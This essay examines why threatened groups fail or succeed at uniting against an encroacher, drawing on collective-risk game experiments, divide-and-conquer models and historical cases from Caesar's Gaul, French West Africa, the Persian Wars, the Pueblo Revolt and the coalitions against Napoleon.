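Milinski and colleagues (2008) designed a widely used game to study this problem in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*. Six people each received €40. In each of ten rounds, every player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever money they had left. If the fund fell short, they faced a 10, 50 or 90 per cent risk of losing all their remaining money, depending on the version of the game.

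If every player paid a fair share of €20, each would be certain to keep the other €20. If nobody paid, each would have a chance of keeping €40. When the risk of losing it is 10 per cent, that chance is worth €36 on average, so refusing to pay makes sense. When the risk is 90 per cent, it is worth €4, and everyone would be far better off paying. Yet even at 90 per cent, only about half the groups reached the target, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later experiment that repeated this version.

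Those players knew exactly how much they needed to raise. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when players don't know the amount. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten, without telling them that the game was related to climate. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips, ten costing 10 cents each and ten costing €1 each. Each contributed chip paid every member of the group 5 cents. If the group contributed too few, each member lost €15.

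In one version the group needed exactly 150 chips, or 15 each. A fair share cost each student €6, so a student who held back risked losing €15 to save at most €6. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and announced how many chips they meant to give, but they were free to give a different number. Eight groups out of ten avoided the loss. In each of the two that failed, a single student gave far less than promised. In another version the students knew the target but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten groups succeeded.

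In two further versions, a spinning wheel chose a target from 100 to 200 chips after the students had contributed. Sixteen of the 20 groups gave too little to have any chance of escaping. The other four had at best a 20 per cent chance, and none of them escaped. The students had proposed about 167 chips per group and pledged nearly as many, but the groups contributed fewer than 80 on average.

The collapse happened because a student loses money, on average, by buying an expensive chip. Once a group has contributed 100 chips, each extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the buyer, and the 5-cent payment raises the gain to 20 cents, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole, so every student wants the others to buy more chips but has no selfish reason to buy any expensive ones. Uncertainty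 about the target has turned a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, like the musket buying in New Zealand.

A little uncertainty about the target should do less harm. If the target lies within a range of ten chips, each chip in that range lowers the risk of missing it by ten percentage points. That is worth €1.50, so a selfish student will pay €1 for the chip. With a range of 20 chips, each chip is worth only 75 cents. Barrett and Dannenberg calculated that cooperation should break down once the range is wider than 15.8 chips, and they tested this on 500 students in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014).

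| Where the target could lie | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The break comes between the second and third rows, as they predicted. The six other groups in the second row still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping, but no group in the third row escaped. The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results, so 200 of the students are probably the same people, and the three middle rows are the new evidence.

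The last column shows that the students with a wide range broke their word more often. They were presumably no less honest than the others, since the experimenters assigned them at random, but they had less reason to keep their promises. An ally's record of keeping promises may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do when nobody knows how many fighters it would take to win.

Threatened polities rarely knew how much joint effort would be enough. Zuangua's interpreters could count the Spaniards in front of them, but not the ships still to come. Miantonomi told the Montauks how bad life under the English would be, but uncertainty about the size of the loss made no difference in these games. He could not tell them how many peoples would have to rise for the plan to work. AI developers may be in a similar position, since none of them knows how much caution would be enough.

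### A heavier burden and a late warning

Groups can miss a target even when they know what it is. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, recruited 750 adults online, aged 18 to 79, and put them in groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens and would lose 90 per cent of what remained if the group missed its target. When the target was 100 tokens, half of the group's total, every group reached it. When it was 150, three-quarters of the total, only 64 per cent did. When the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200, 28 per cent of groups raised 150.

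Uncertainty did less harm when the burden was lighter. Groups facing a target between 50 and 150 contributed about as much as those who knew it was 100. Earlier experiments had found otherwise, and Hurlstone and colleagues think their result differed because they used a narrower range.

The experimenters also told some groups halfway through that the target was higher than expected, but that its position was now known more precisely. Players gave much more after this warning, but only 28 per cent of groups reached 150 tokens after a fairly precise warning and 36 per cent after a very precise one. Neither rate was reliably better than that of groups who faced the high, uncertain target from the start and got no warning. In an earlier experiment, where the target stayed where players expected it, a warning that removed 90 per cent of the uncertainty raised cooperation but one that removed 70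 per cent did not, according to Lancaster University's *Uncertainty and cooperation in the fight against climate change*.

In a shared-disaster game that *When Fairness Is Not Enough* describes, unequal groups behaved differently from Big and Little Atlantis. The poor contributed a disproportionately large share, whereas Olson and Zeckhauser expected the largest member to overpay. The difference may be that Big Atlantis can pay for a worthwhile defence by itself. In the repeat of Milinski's game with unequal starting sums, the richest player had €60 and the group needed €120, so even that player could not reach the target alone and could wait for the others to panic and contribute.

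*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups did better when members could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, even if they came from different cultures. Committed free-riders, however, did not respond to these messages. This is roughly what one would expect if talking reduces distrust but does not change the gain from free-riding.

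### Does a common threat create unity?

A common danger does not reliably unite a group by making its members feel closer, though many people expect it to. Stein (1976), in *Conflict and Cohesion*, reviewed research on this in sociology, anthropology, psychology and political science. He found that whether conflict with outsiders united a group depended on other conditions. Scholars often assumed that it did and could easily find examples, but the studies did not consistently support them.

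A later review, *The Conflict–Cohesion Hypothesis* (2011), is more positive about some of the effects. Past work suggests that conflict between groups affects the emotional bonds within each group and encourages members to make sacrifices for it, but also encourages stereotypes about outsiders. Those stereotypes could make an alliance harder to form, because the Narragansetts were outsiders to the Montauks, and a threat that unites each people may not make it like its neighbours any better.

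Even within one country, a foreign threat doesn't reliably unite people. In *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?*, Myrick (2021) examined whether foreign threats reduce the divisions between American political parties. She found that they explain little about disagreement over foreign policy or how much ordinary Americans dislike the other party. People's responses depended on the political situation at home when the threat appeared. If Americans, who share one government and one army, don't reliably unite against a foreign danger, there is little reason to expect Qin's six rivals to do so.

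A feeling of unity would not remove the difficulties. Affection should reduce free-riding, since it gives a village some reason to care about the other nine. But villagers who love their neighbours may still doubt that the neighbours will come, and that doubt can make a stag hunt fail.

### Can students stand in for states?

Students playing for €15 are in a very different position from a royal council deciding on war. They play anonymously for about an hour and never have to deal with each other again in the same roles. Kings could exchange hostages, marry into each other's families and take revenge on a deserter years later, which should make cooperation easier than it was in Magdeburg.

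Other differences made cooperation easier for the students. They had no old wars to remember and no reason to think that a partner would attack them after a success. They were equally rich, they all knew the rules, and even when the target was uncertain, they were told the exact odds. The disaster also struck all ten players at once. A real encroacher often attacks one polity at a time, which gives those further away a reason to hope that it will stop. If groups fail even with these advantages, there is some reason to worry about councils that had none of them.

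A state also does not decide as one person. Milinski (2015) came closer to real diplomacy in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three. But these countries had no army that might mutiny and no rival faction like Maxixcatl's, which could gain from peace while the general was winning.

The percentages therefore don't carry over to alliances between kingdoms. An alliance of ten kingdoms won't necessarily have an 80 per cent chance of success if its members know how many soldiers they need. The pattern is more believable, because Barrett and Dannenberg derived the breaking point from the payoffs before testing it, and kings can also compare costs with benefits. Hurlstone and colleagues found that uncertainty also reduced cooperation among older adults when the burden was heavy, so the effect isn't limited to German undergraduates.

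The games leave out the encroacher. The danger in them is a number on a wheel, so there is no enemy to offer three of the ten players their money back if they stop contributing. Qin's envoys regularly made offers of that kind.

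## How does an encroacher break up an alliance, and what does it cost?

Qin gave up very little to break up the alliance of Chu and Qi. It promised the king of Chu land but gave him only one per cent of it, and it offered Qi nothing. The promise was a selective offer, meaning a reward or threat aimed at some members of a group to get them to leave the rest.

Few encroachers can cheat like that often, because the next king will have heard about it. But even an encroacher who delivers everything promised may have to reward only one or two members of a large alliance, and some ways of splitting an alliance require almost no resources.

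### Bribes, threats, silence and suspicion

Posner and colleagues examine the outsider's methods in two games, one of which is the stag hunt. In the earlier example of this game, two polities get 4 each if they resist together, 3 if they play safe and 0 if they resist alone, so each resists only if it is more than 75 per cent sure the other will too.

Suppose the encroacher offers one neighbour 1.1 to play safe. Playing safe is now worth 4.1 to that neighbour, more than a joint victory, so it drops out however much it trusts the other. The other can no longer win, so it plays safe too, and the encroacher has removed both opponents by paying only one. Qin's offer to Chu took Qi out of the fight in much the same way.

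A threat instead lowers what a polity can expect from resisting alone. If the encroacher will punish a lone resister so badly that it loses 6 instead of getting nothing, each polity must be 90 per cent sure that the other will resist too before it resists. Threats are attractive to an encroacher because it never has to carry out a successful one.

In 57 BC the Belgae of northern Gaul combined against Julius Caesar. The Bellovaci had promised the largest contingent, 60,000 men. Caesar's *Gallic War* records that he urged his Gallic ally Diviciacus to help keep the enemy's forces apart, so that the Romans would not have to fight so many at once. Diviciacus led his people, the Aedui, towards the Bellovaci's land. When the Bellovaci heard this, they insisted on going home, and the allied camp broke up.

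The Belgae agreed to help whichever people Caesar attacked first, but three of the peoples surrendered to him in turn. The Nervii fought with only two neighbours and lost. Caesar is the only witness, and he mentions that the Belgae were also running out of food, so they might have dispersed anyway.

Cutting communication between polities makes each less sure that the others will join the fight, even though the payoffs stay the same. A council that would be 90 per cent sure of its neighbour after exchanging envoys may be only 60 per cent sure without them, and it will stay at home. Rome cut communication by law. According to the historian Livy, after it put down a revolt of its Latin neighbours in 338 BC, it forbade most of them to hold councils, trade or marry with one another, though each town could still deal with Rome.

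An encroacher can also make the allies doubt what they hear without interfering with their envoys, as Qin did with its rumour at the court of Wei. The weaker side can use this method too. In 480 BC the Athenian commander Themistocles carved messages on rocks where the invading Persian fleet would stop for water, urging the Ionian Greeks who served in that fleet to desert. Herodotus thought Themistocles also had in mind that, if the Ionians ignored the messages, the Persian king Xerxes might still hear of them and stop trusting the Ionians in battle.

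Themistocles' messages didn't work very well, and few Ionians deserted. When some Phoenician captains accused the Ionians of treachery at the battle of Salamis, Xerxes had just seen an Ionian ship fight bravely, so he had the Phoenicians beheaded instead. But carving the messages took Themistocles very little effort, so he risked little by trying.

### Partners who will meet again

Neighbours who deal with each other year after year have another reason to cooperate, since one that cheats loses the other's cooperation in later years. Posner and colleagues model this as an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the musket example, the two tribes get 3 each if neither buys guns and 1 each if both do, while a tribe that buys alone gets 4. Suppose they agree not to buy, and each will start buying permanently as soon as it catches the other cheating.

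Keeping the agreement is then at least as good as cheating, as long as each year they have at least a one-in-three chance of still dealing with each other the next. At exactly one in three, both choices are worth 4.5 over the whole relationship (cheating brings 4 at once and 0.5 later).

If a trader pays one tribe a single sum of 1 to break the agreement, the required chance rises to 50 per cent. If he instead hides the first year's sales, so that the cheat gets 4 twice before its neighbour finds out, it rises to about 58 per cent. In this example, secrecy weakens the agreement more than the bribe does, and it may well cost the trader less.

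### The price of a pivotal member

Economists have studied the cost of splitting a group mostly in business. In what they call naked exclusion, a monopolist pays customers to sign exclusive contracts in order to keep a competitor out. The competitor needs a certain number of uncommitted customers to cover its setup costs, so the monopolist only has to sign enough customers to leave it short of that number.

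Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studied how one party makes separate deals with many others when each deal affects the rest. He found that the effect of requiring that party to offer everyone the same contract depends on whether people become more or less eager to deal when others do. Threatened polities usually become more eager, because each neighbour that settles with the encroacher leaves the others with less hope of winning.

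Suppose three polities each have 10 to lose, fighting costs them nothing, and it takes all three to win. Each is then a pivotal member, one whose departure makes the alliance fail. If the encroacher pays any one of them slightly more than 10, that polity does better by leaving, even if it is sure the other two would fight. The other two then cannot win and get nothing. Compensating all three would have cost the encroacher 30.

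If any two of the three can hold out without the third, buying one achieves nothing. The encroacher has to buy two, for about 20. In general, it must buy enough members to leave the alliance one short of the number it needs.

| Members | Needed to win | Members to buy | Approximate price | Price of compensating everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 30 |
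| 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | 7 | 4 | 40 | 100 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 | 60 | 100 |

An alliance of ten that needs all its members costs no more to break than an alliance of three that also needs all its members, although the encroacher stands to gain more than three times as much from breaking the larger one. Each member beyond the number needed to win adds about 10 to the cost. When members have unequal amounts to lose, the encroacher will start with the cheapest. If the three polities have 4, 10 and 16 to lose and all of them are needed to win, the encroacher can break the alliance for slightly over 4.

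These prices apply when the polities trust each other completely. Suppose the alliance needs all three to fight, and one polity thinks each of its two partners is only 80 per cent likely to do so. It then expects the alliance to succeed 64 per cent of the time, so it will leave for anything above 6.4. An encroacher can therefore offer a smaller bribe if it first spreads a rumour that makes the partners doubt each other.

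### Secret offers

Spare members reliably raise the encroacher's price only if each polity can find out who has already accepted payment. Suppose any two of the three polities can win, and their victory would protect the third as well. A polity that is sure the other two will fight loses nothing by standing aside, so it will do so for a payment of 1. If the encroacher secretly makes this offer to all three, it buys the whole alliance for 3 instead of 20. This fails if the polities tell each other about the offers, because a polity that knows a partner has left also knows the alliance can't win without it, and will want 10.

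When it takes all three to win, though, secrecy can work against the encroacher. If the others see the encroacher pay one polity, they know they can't win and may surrender for nothing. If the payment is secret, they still expect to win, and the encroacher has to fight or pay them too. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, found that divide-and-conquer offers can succeed when everyone sees them, but not when they are private and someone who gets an unexpected offer doesn't change his mind about what the others were offered.

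Experiments on exclusive contracts give mixed results on whether secrecy helps a seller shut out a competitor. In *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier (2009) had people play a seller and two buyers. In the working paper of the same title, Landeo and Spier (2007) reported that secret offers weakened the seller's power to exclude. But in another experiment, described in *Naked Exclusion: Towards a Behavioral Approach to Exclusive Dealing*, letting the seller treat buyers differently raised exclusion only when the seller could approach them one after another and in secret. Approaching buyers in turn may explain the difference, because the seller can use what the first buyer did when dealing with the next.

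Landeo and Spier also varied whether the buyers could talk to each other. When the seller had to make both buyers the same offer, the game resembled a stag hunt, and talking helped the buyers get better terms and made the seller less likely to shut out the competitor. But sellers who could make different offers responded to communication between the buyers by favouring one of them, and exclusion became more common than under equal offers. Buyers who can talk are harder to fool, so the seller has more reason to win one over with a better offer.

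Exclusion was also significantly more common when a person playing the seller chose the offers than when the experimenters fixed them. Nobody played this role in the climate games, so their results may understate how easily groups break up when somebody is trying to divide them.

### Bribes that nobody has to pay

A ruler may be able to keep people divided with a bribe he never pays. In *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (2004), the economists Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier tried to explain how rulers such as Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire could plunder their countries for decades even though almost everyone would have gained by removing them.

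Suppose a ruler takes 4 a year from the north and 4 from the south, and only both regions together can overthrow him. If the north revolts, he will take another 5 from it and give that 5 to the south. The south would save 4 by joining the revolt but gains 5 by refusing, so it refuses. The north can foresee this, so it never revolts. The same threat deters the south. The ruler collects 8 every year and pays out nothing. Even if he had to pay the bribe, the money would come from the region that revolted.

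The regions must believe that the ruler would pay the bribes. Acemoglu and his colleagues argue that foreign aid and income from minerals help such rulers by giving them money to buy off opponents. Richer groups are harder to buy off. If the theory is right, historians who find no record of a payment may wrongly conclude that bribery played no part.

Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, tested a divider of this kind in the laboratory. They recruited 378 people at universities in the United States and Australia and compared them with 144 from an earlier experiment. Each group of three had a leader, who could rob one or both of the others. He took 6 from each person he robbed, but half was lost, so he gained 3. If he robbed only one, he could give 1 of his 3 to the other, the beneficiary. The robbery failed only if both of the others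 challenged him, and a challenge cost money whether or not it worked.

A leader could gain 6 by robbing both people, but kept only 2 by dividing them. In the first ten rounds, when leaders tried to rob both, the victims joined forces and stopped them 69 per cent of the time. Leaders learned to accept the smaller sum, and after those rounds more than 95 per cent of robberies had one victim and one beneficiary.

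A selfish beneficiary should never challenge the leader, because she would be paying to give up her bribe. Some beneficiaries did so anyway, presumably because they disliked what the leader was doing. The leader could then retaliate. In one version, where groups stayed together for eight rounds, nine leaders began by dividing the pair and met resistance from the beneficiary alone. Eight of them then made her the next victim. Of another 13 leaders who met resistance from both people, ten also made the beneficiary the next victim.

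To test whether fear of this punishment mattered, Cason and Mui shuffled the labels each round so that the leader could not tell who had defied him. Beneficiaries then resisted 30.2 per cent of the time instead of 12.8 per cent, and joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 per cent. A ruler therefore seems to gain a good deal from being able to identify who defied him.

Private messages helped too. Leaders robbed somebody 92.5 per cent of the time when partners changed every round and could not send messages. The rate fell to 75.3 per cent when the two potential victims could tell each other whether they meant to resist. It was 67.4 per cent when the same three people stayed together for 50 rounds without messages, which was not significantly different from the rate with messages alone. It fell below 45 per cent when groups had both messages and fixed partners.

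The messages were not binding, and the beneficiary's mattered more than the victim's. When the beneficiary did not say she would resist, the pair stopped the leader at most 4 per cent of the time, even if the victim had promised to fight. When both said they would resist, they stopped him between 48 and 70 per cent of the time, depending on the version. The victim's promise adds little information because everyone already expects her to be angry.

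*Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015) found that successful joint resistance rose from 15 to 58 per cent when people could write freely instead of sending a more restricted message. *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (2015) reports that small groups making each decision together used divide-and-conquer tactics, and resisted them, at the same rates as individuals.

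In these games the bribe to the beneficiary was always 1, so a leader who met resistance could not raise it. Landeo and Spier's sellers could choose their offers, and they responded to communication by dividing the buyers more often. A real encroacher could also choose his offers. He would want to read his targets' messages too, and Cason and Mui point out that rulers and employers gain by making their subordinates' conversations observable. In their experiment the leader knew that the others were talking but could not see what they said.

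### One at a time in West Africa

After the Belgian camp broke up, Caesar could take on its members separately. An encroacher who attacks in sequence needs to bribe fewer people, because those not yet under attack may stay out without a bribe. In the model by Che and colleagues, an attacker who starts with one victim always does at least as well as one who attacks both together. If the other victim joins in, the attacker faces the two-front war he would have had anyway, and if she stays out, he can decide later whether to attack her.

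They also consider why the second victim might not help the first. A non-aggression treaty can reassure her and leave her neighbour exposed. She may imagine that her neutrality will earn the attacker's goodwill, though it doesn't make her land less attractive to him. If there are further victims behind her, she may expect their help when her turn comes, and so see less need to help the first.

France fought and made truces in this way in West Africa. In the 1880s its officers were pushing inland from Senegal towards the River Niger with small forces of mostly African soldiers. Three strong rulers stood in their way. Ahmadu governed the Tukulor empire from Ségou, on the Niger. Samori Touré had built a state to the south, in what is now Guinea. Tiéba ruled Kénédougou from the walled town of Sikasso, in the south of today's Mali.

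Samori had been fighting the French since 1882. In 1886 and 1887 a revolt led by the Muslim preacher Mahmadu Lamine threatened the French supply line. The French needed peace elsewhere, so they signed treaties with Samori in both years and with Ahmadu in 1887. Samori used the peace to besiege Tiéba in Sikasso. He gave up after more than a year, having lost many of his best men, and much of his own empire rebelled. Tiéba signed a treaty with France in 1888, which gave him a powerful friend against Samori.

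Louis Archinard, who took over the French command that year, made another treaty with Samori early in 1889. He took Ségou from Ahmadu in April 1890 and Nioro, Ahmadu's other main stronghold, on New Year's Day 1891. Three months later he attacked Samori.

| Years | Whom the French were fighting | Who had signed a treaty with them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1886–87 | Mahmadu Lamine | Samori and Ahmadu |
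| 1890–91 | Ahmadu | Samori and Tiéba |
| 1891–92 | Samori | Tiéba |
| 1898 | Babemba, Tiéba's brother and successor, and then Samori | No strong ruler in the region |

France lost little more than time through the truces. Ahmadu and Samori seem to have eventually sought an understanding against the French, but by then Ahmadu had lost most of what he could have contributed. French troops stormed Sikasso in May 1898 and captured Samori that September.

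The bystander in Che and colleagues' model stays out because she doubts that she is a target. That may describe Tiéba, whom the French treated as a friend and whose worst enemy was Samori. It fits Samori badly, because he had been fighting France for years before Archinard marched on Ségou. He had other reasons to want peace, since he had a rebellion to put down and was buying thousands of modern rifles, largely through British Sierra Leone.

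A truce favours whichever side uses the time better. Samori's new army held out for another seven years, so his truces were not obviously foolish. But he spent the first truce attacking Sikasso, and France used the last one to remove the Tukulor empire. If he had stayed at war throughout, the French might have struggled to spare a column for Ségou, though he might also have been defeated first.

Che and colleagues find that a costlier attack can divide its victims more easily, so trying to prevent such campaigns by making aggression expensive could backfire. In one of their examples, the victims unite and deter every attack when the attacker's cost is just under a quarter of the most a victim could be worth to him. Once the cost passes a quarter, the chance of an attack jumps to about 94 per cent. The exact figures depend on the example's assumptions, and attacks become rarer again as the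 cost rises further.

### Did colonial powers plan to divide?

The sequence in the table looks like a plan, and some officials did write as if they had one. In 1859, two years after the Indian rebellion, Lord Elphinstone, the governor of Bombay, wrote in his advice on reorganising the army that *divide et impera* was the old Roman motto "and it should be ours". Joseph Gallieni, the French commander when Samori and Ahmadu signed their treaties of 1887, later governed Madagascar. In 1898 he instructed his officers there to identify local hatreds and rivalries and use them for France's benefit, by setting some groups against others.

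Other historians see mostly improvisation. In *The Conquest of the Western Sudan* (1969), A. S. Kanya-Forstner argued that officers in the field drove French expansion there, often against the wishes of the government in Paris. Archinard attacked Samori in 1891 without permission. On this view, the French made peace with whomever they were too weak to fight that season, and broke it when they had the troops or an ambitious commander. An officer with a few hundred soldiers and a long supply line would have done this even without a policy of divide and rule.

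There is a similar dispute about British India. In 1906 a deputation of prominent Muslims asked the viceroy for separate elections in which Muslims would choose their own representatives, and Britain granted them in 1909. Those who think Britain deliberately divided Indians suspect that officials encouraged the request. Others reply that the deputation had its own reasons to fear a Hindu majority, and that officials may have welcomed the division without creating it.

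Both views can be right about different decisions. Caesar and Qin's ministers clearly meant to split particular alliances, and a ruler who makes peace with one enemy just before attacking another does so deliberately. We have much less evidence that anyone planned the division of a whole region decades ahead. The famous statements of the policy also came late. By 1859 the British had been conquering India for a century, and Gallieni wrote his instructions after the campaigns in which he had learned his trade. These statements may have made a doctrine of what the British and Gallieni, or their predecessors, first did because they were short of men.

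The records could overstate or understate how much officials had planned. Officials liked to look clever afterwards, so their accounts make improvisation look like strategy, but a man who had secretly paid for a rumour had good reason to write nothing down. For the peoples concerned, whether a division had been plotted mattered mainly when they were deciding how to respond. Exposing a real plot, such as a forged letter, can bring allies back together. It would have done little to reconcile Tiéba with Samori, because Samori really had besieged his town.

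## What made some alliances hold, and would unity have been enough?

Samori and Tiéba never settled their quarrel, but some peoples with equally bitter quarrels set them aside, at least long enough to fight a war together.

### The Greeks against Persia

In 481 BCE King Xerxes of Persia was gathering an army to conquer mainland Greece, and the cities that meant to resist him sent delegates to a meeting. According to Herodotus's *Histories*, they first ended their wars with one another, above all the one between Athens and the nearby island of Aegina. They then sent spies to look at Xerxes' army, and envoys to ask for help from Argos, Crete, Corcyra (today's Corfu) and Gelon, the ruler of Syracuse in Sicily.

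None of the four helped. Argos had recently lost some 6,000 men in a war with Sparta and asked for a thirty-year truce and half the command. Corcyra promised sixty ships but kept them off the south coast of Greece until it knew who had won. Gelon had the most to offer but would come only as a commander, and he may have been busy with a Carthaginian invasion anyway. The Cretans said an oracle had warned them not to help.

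After the war, the winners set up a bronze column of intertwined snakes at Delphi, inscribed with the names of the cities that had fought. It lists 31, according to the Center for Hellenic Studies' *III. Panhellenic Monuments of the Persian Wars in General*, and two were probably added later. One of these was the island of Tenos, which was listed for bringing the Greeks important news just before the battle of Salamis.

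The historian Paul Cartledge, interviewed for The Art of Manliness' *The Spartans at Thermopylae*, calls the Greek league against Xerxes a "really tiny alliance". The Past's *Counting cities* reports that a research centre has identified 1,035 Greek city-states, so the allies made up about 3 per cent of them. That share understates the league's size, because the total covers several centuries and includes cities in Spain and on the Black Sea, as well as many that Persia already ruled. But even among the cities in Xerxes' path, most either supported him or stayed out of the war, according to HistoryNet.

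Sparta led the Greek alliance against Persia on land and at sea. Cartledge explains that most of the members already belonged to Sparta's own league, where they had sworn to follow the Spartans wherever they led. Athens had by far the biggest fleet and had hoped to command the allied navy, but the others said they would sooner break it up than serve under Athenians. Herodotus praises Athens for giving way, but adds that it did so only while it badly needed the others. Once the danger had passed, Athens took the command from Sparta on a pretext.

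The league also tried to deter cities from joining Persia. Its members swore that if they won, they would make every city that had submitted willingly pay a tithe to the god at Delphi, as Key to Umbria's *Roman Republic* recounts.

The Greek alliance nearly broke up anyway. After losing at Salamis in 480, Xerxes went home and left his general Mardonius in Greece with an army. Mardonius made an offer to Athens alone. The king would forgive the Athenians, return their land, give them any other land they wanted, let them keep their own laws, and rebuild the temples he had burned. They refused. The Spartans and their neighbours had promised to march north, but they were busy finishing a wall across the isthmus that leads to southern Greece and did not come, so the Athenians had to abandon their city for the second time in a year. Mardonius occupied it and repeated his offer.

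Athenian envoys then went to Sparta and warned that Athens might have to accept. A visitor from the city of Tegea pointed out that the Spartans' wall would be useless if the Athenian fleet joined the Persians, who could then sail round it. The Spartans sent 5,000 men north that night, and the allies destroyed Mardonius's army at Plataea.

Athens was a pivotal member, and Mardonius was right to bid for it. But his offer also gave the Athenians a threat they could use, and that threat ended the free-riding. Unlike Big Atlantis in Olson and Zeckhauser's example, Athens could make such a threat believable, because it had already lost its land and had somewhere else to go.

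The Greek alliance against Persia held together "only a little while" before Athens and Sparta and their allies fought each other, according to Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War* (translated by Charles Forster Smith, 1919). Suspicion began almost at once. Sparta proposed to expel from a common council the cities that had not fought Persia. According to the passage of Plutarch in CSUN's *After the Persian Wars*, the Athenian Themistocles got the proposal rejected because he feared that Sparta would control the votes of those who remained.

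### The Pueblo Revolt

The Pueblos of New Mexico started with fewer advantages than the Greeks. They lived in dozens of separate towns under Spanish rule and spoke several unrelated languages, so the rebels used Spanish to talk to each other, according to TheCollector's *How the Pueblo Revolt Became the Native Uprising That Expelled the Spanish*. The Spanish had also forbidden them to ride horses.

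In 1675 the governor arrested 47 Pueblo religious leaders for sorcery. He hanged three, had most of the others whipped, and released the survivors only when armed men came to demand them. One of those freed was Po'pay, from the town of Ohkay Owingeh. He went to Taos, the northernmost pueblo, and spent the next few years planning a revolt.

Runners carried his messages on foot in two rounds, according to New Mexico History's *Pueblo Runners and the Pueblo Revolt*. In the late spring of 1680 they took painted deerskins from town to town, announcing a rising at the new moon in August. In August they went out again with knotted cords of maguey fibre. Each town untied one knot every morning, and the last knot was the signal for war. Runners who gave away the secret faced death.

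The towns were to kill or drive out the Spaniards living near them and then march together on Santa Fe, the capital. Towns speaking five languages pledged to join, as did the Zuni, the Hopi and some Apaches, according to Smithsonian Magazine (2026).

The secret did get out. People from Pecos, one of the largest pueblos, warned the Spaniards. In 1696 a later governor, Diego de Vargas, was still praising their loyalty for this, in a letter that opens the National Park Service's *Their Own Worst Enemies, 1680-1704*. On 9 August the Spaniards caught two of the runners, so Po'pay brought the rising forward from the 11th to the 10th.

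Miantonomi had announced his similar plan forty days ahead, which gave informers time to reach the English. Po'pay's people kept their plan secret for months, and the Spaniards had only one day to act once they had proof. The Spaniards could find only 170 men with arms, against perhaps 2,000 Pueblo fighters. About 400 Spaniards died, and the rest fled some 500 kilometres south to El Paso.

The Pueblos had good reason to rebel earlier but took eighty years to do it. CNM's *The First American Revolution* lists their disunity as one cause of the delay, along with Spanish weapons and the ways people had found to live with Spanish rule. Drought, famine and disease then made that rule much harder to bear. They struck all the towns at about the same time, so nobody had to be persuaded that a neighbour's trouble would one day reach them too.

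Once the Spaniards had gone, the towns had little to hold them together. Po'pay tried to rule them and soon lost his following. The drought went on, Apaches raided, and some of the towns fought one another. Vargas marched in with a small force in 1692 and met almost no resistance. When he came back with settlers the next year, he had to storm Santa Fe, with help from Pecos warriors. A second revolt in 1696 failed because many towns stayed out.

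Even so, the first revolt permanently ended the *encomienda*, under which Spanish colonists had collected tribute from each pueblo, and Spanish priests interfered less with Pueblo ceremonies afterwards.

### The coalitions against Napoleon

Between 1792 and 1815 the great powers of Europe formed a series of coalitions against France, and for twenty years France broke them up. Prussia left the first coalition in 1795, largely because it wanted its army free for the partition of Poland. Austria left in 1797, and Napoleon, then a general, gave it Venice, which he had just conquered. Russia quit the second coalition after quarrelling with Austria.

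In 1805 Prussia stayed out of the third coalition and accepted Hanover from Napoleon as its reward. The next summer it learned that he had secretly offered to return Hanover to Britain. Prussia went to war in anger, but Austria, its best potential ally, had already been beaten, and Napoleon destroyed the Prussian army in October. The king of Chu had made the same mistake when he attacked Qin in anger after it cheated him of his 600 *li*.

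Britain, Austria, Russia and Prussia signed the Treaty of Chaumont in March 1814, when their armies were already in France. They meant to fight on unless Napoleon accepted the French borders of 1792 (Dugdale-Pointon, 2001, *Treaty of Chaumont, 9th March 1814*). The treaty's terms, which Hansard printed that May, seem to respond to the failures of earlier alliances.

| What had gone wrong | What the treaty required |
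| --- | --- |
| Allies made their own deals | No one may negotiate or sign a peace without the others |
| Allies left the fighting to others | Each keeps 150,000 men in the field, not counting garrisons |
| Allies ran out of money | Britain pays £5 million for 1814, split equally among the other three |
| Allies doubted one another's efforts | Each may send officers to the others' armies to report home |
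| France recovered and came back | Each sends 60,000 men if France attacks any of them in the next twenty years |

Britain paid each ally about £139,000 a month, so an ally that deserted would lose the remaining instalments. It also promised to keep paying for two months after the peace, or four in Russia's case, to get the soldiers home. Britain could provide its own share of the troops by hiring foreigners, which suited a country that had money but was short of men.

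The treaty came too late to be credited with the victory. Napoleon had already lost one army in Russia in 1812 and another at Leipzig in 1813, and he abdicated about a month after the ministers signed it. Its main clauses were not new either. Prussia had promised Britain in 1793 that it would not make peace without it, and in 1794 Britain and the Dutch agreed to pay for some 62,000 Prussian troops. Prussia took the money, did very little with the troops and made a separate peace the following spring.

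Paul Schroeder, the historian who attacked Waltz's account of Europe, thought the powers had changed their minds about Napoleon himself. Each had tried making a deal with him and found that he would not keep it. Napoleon confirmed this in the winter of 1813–14 by passing up several chances for a negotiated peace. Austria had been the most likely to settle, since its emperor was Napoleon's father-in-law.

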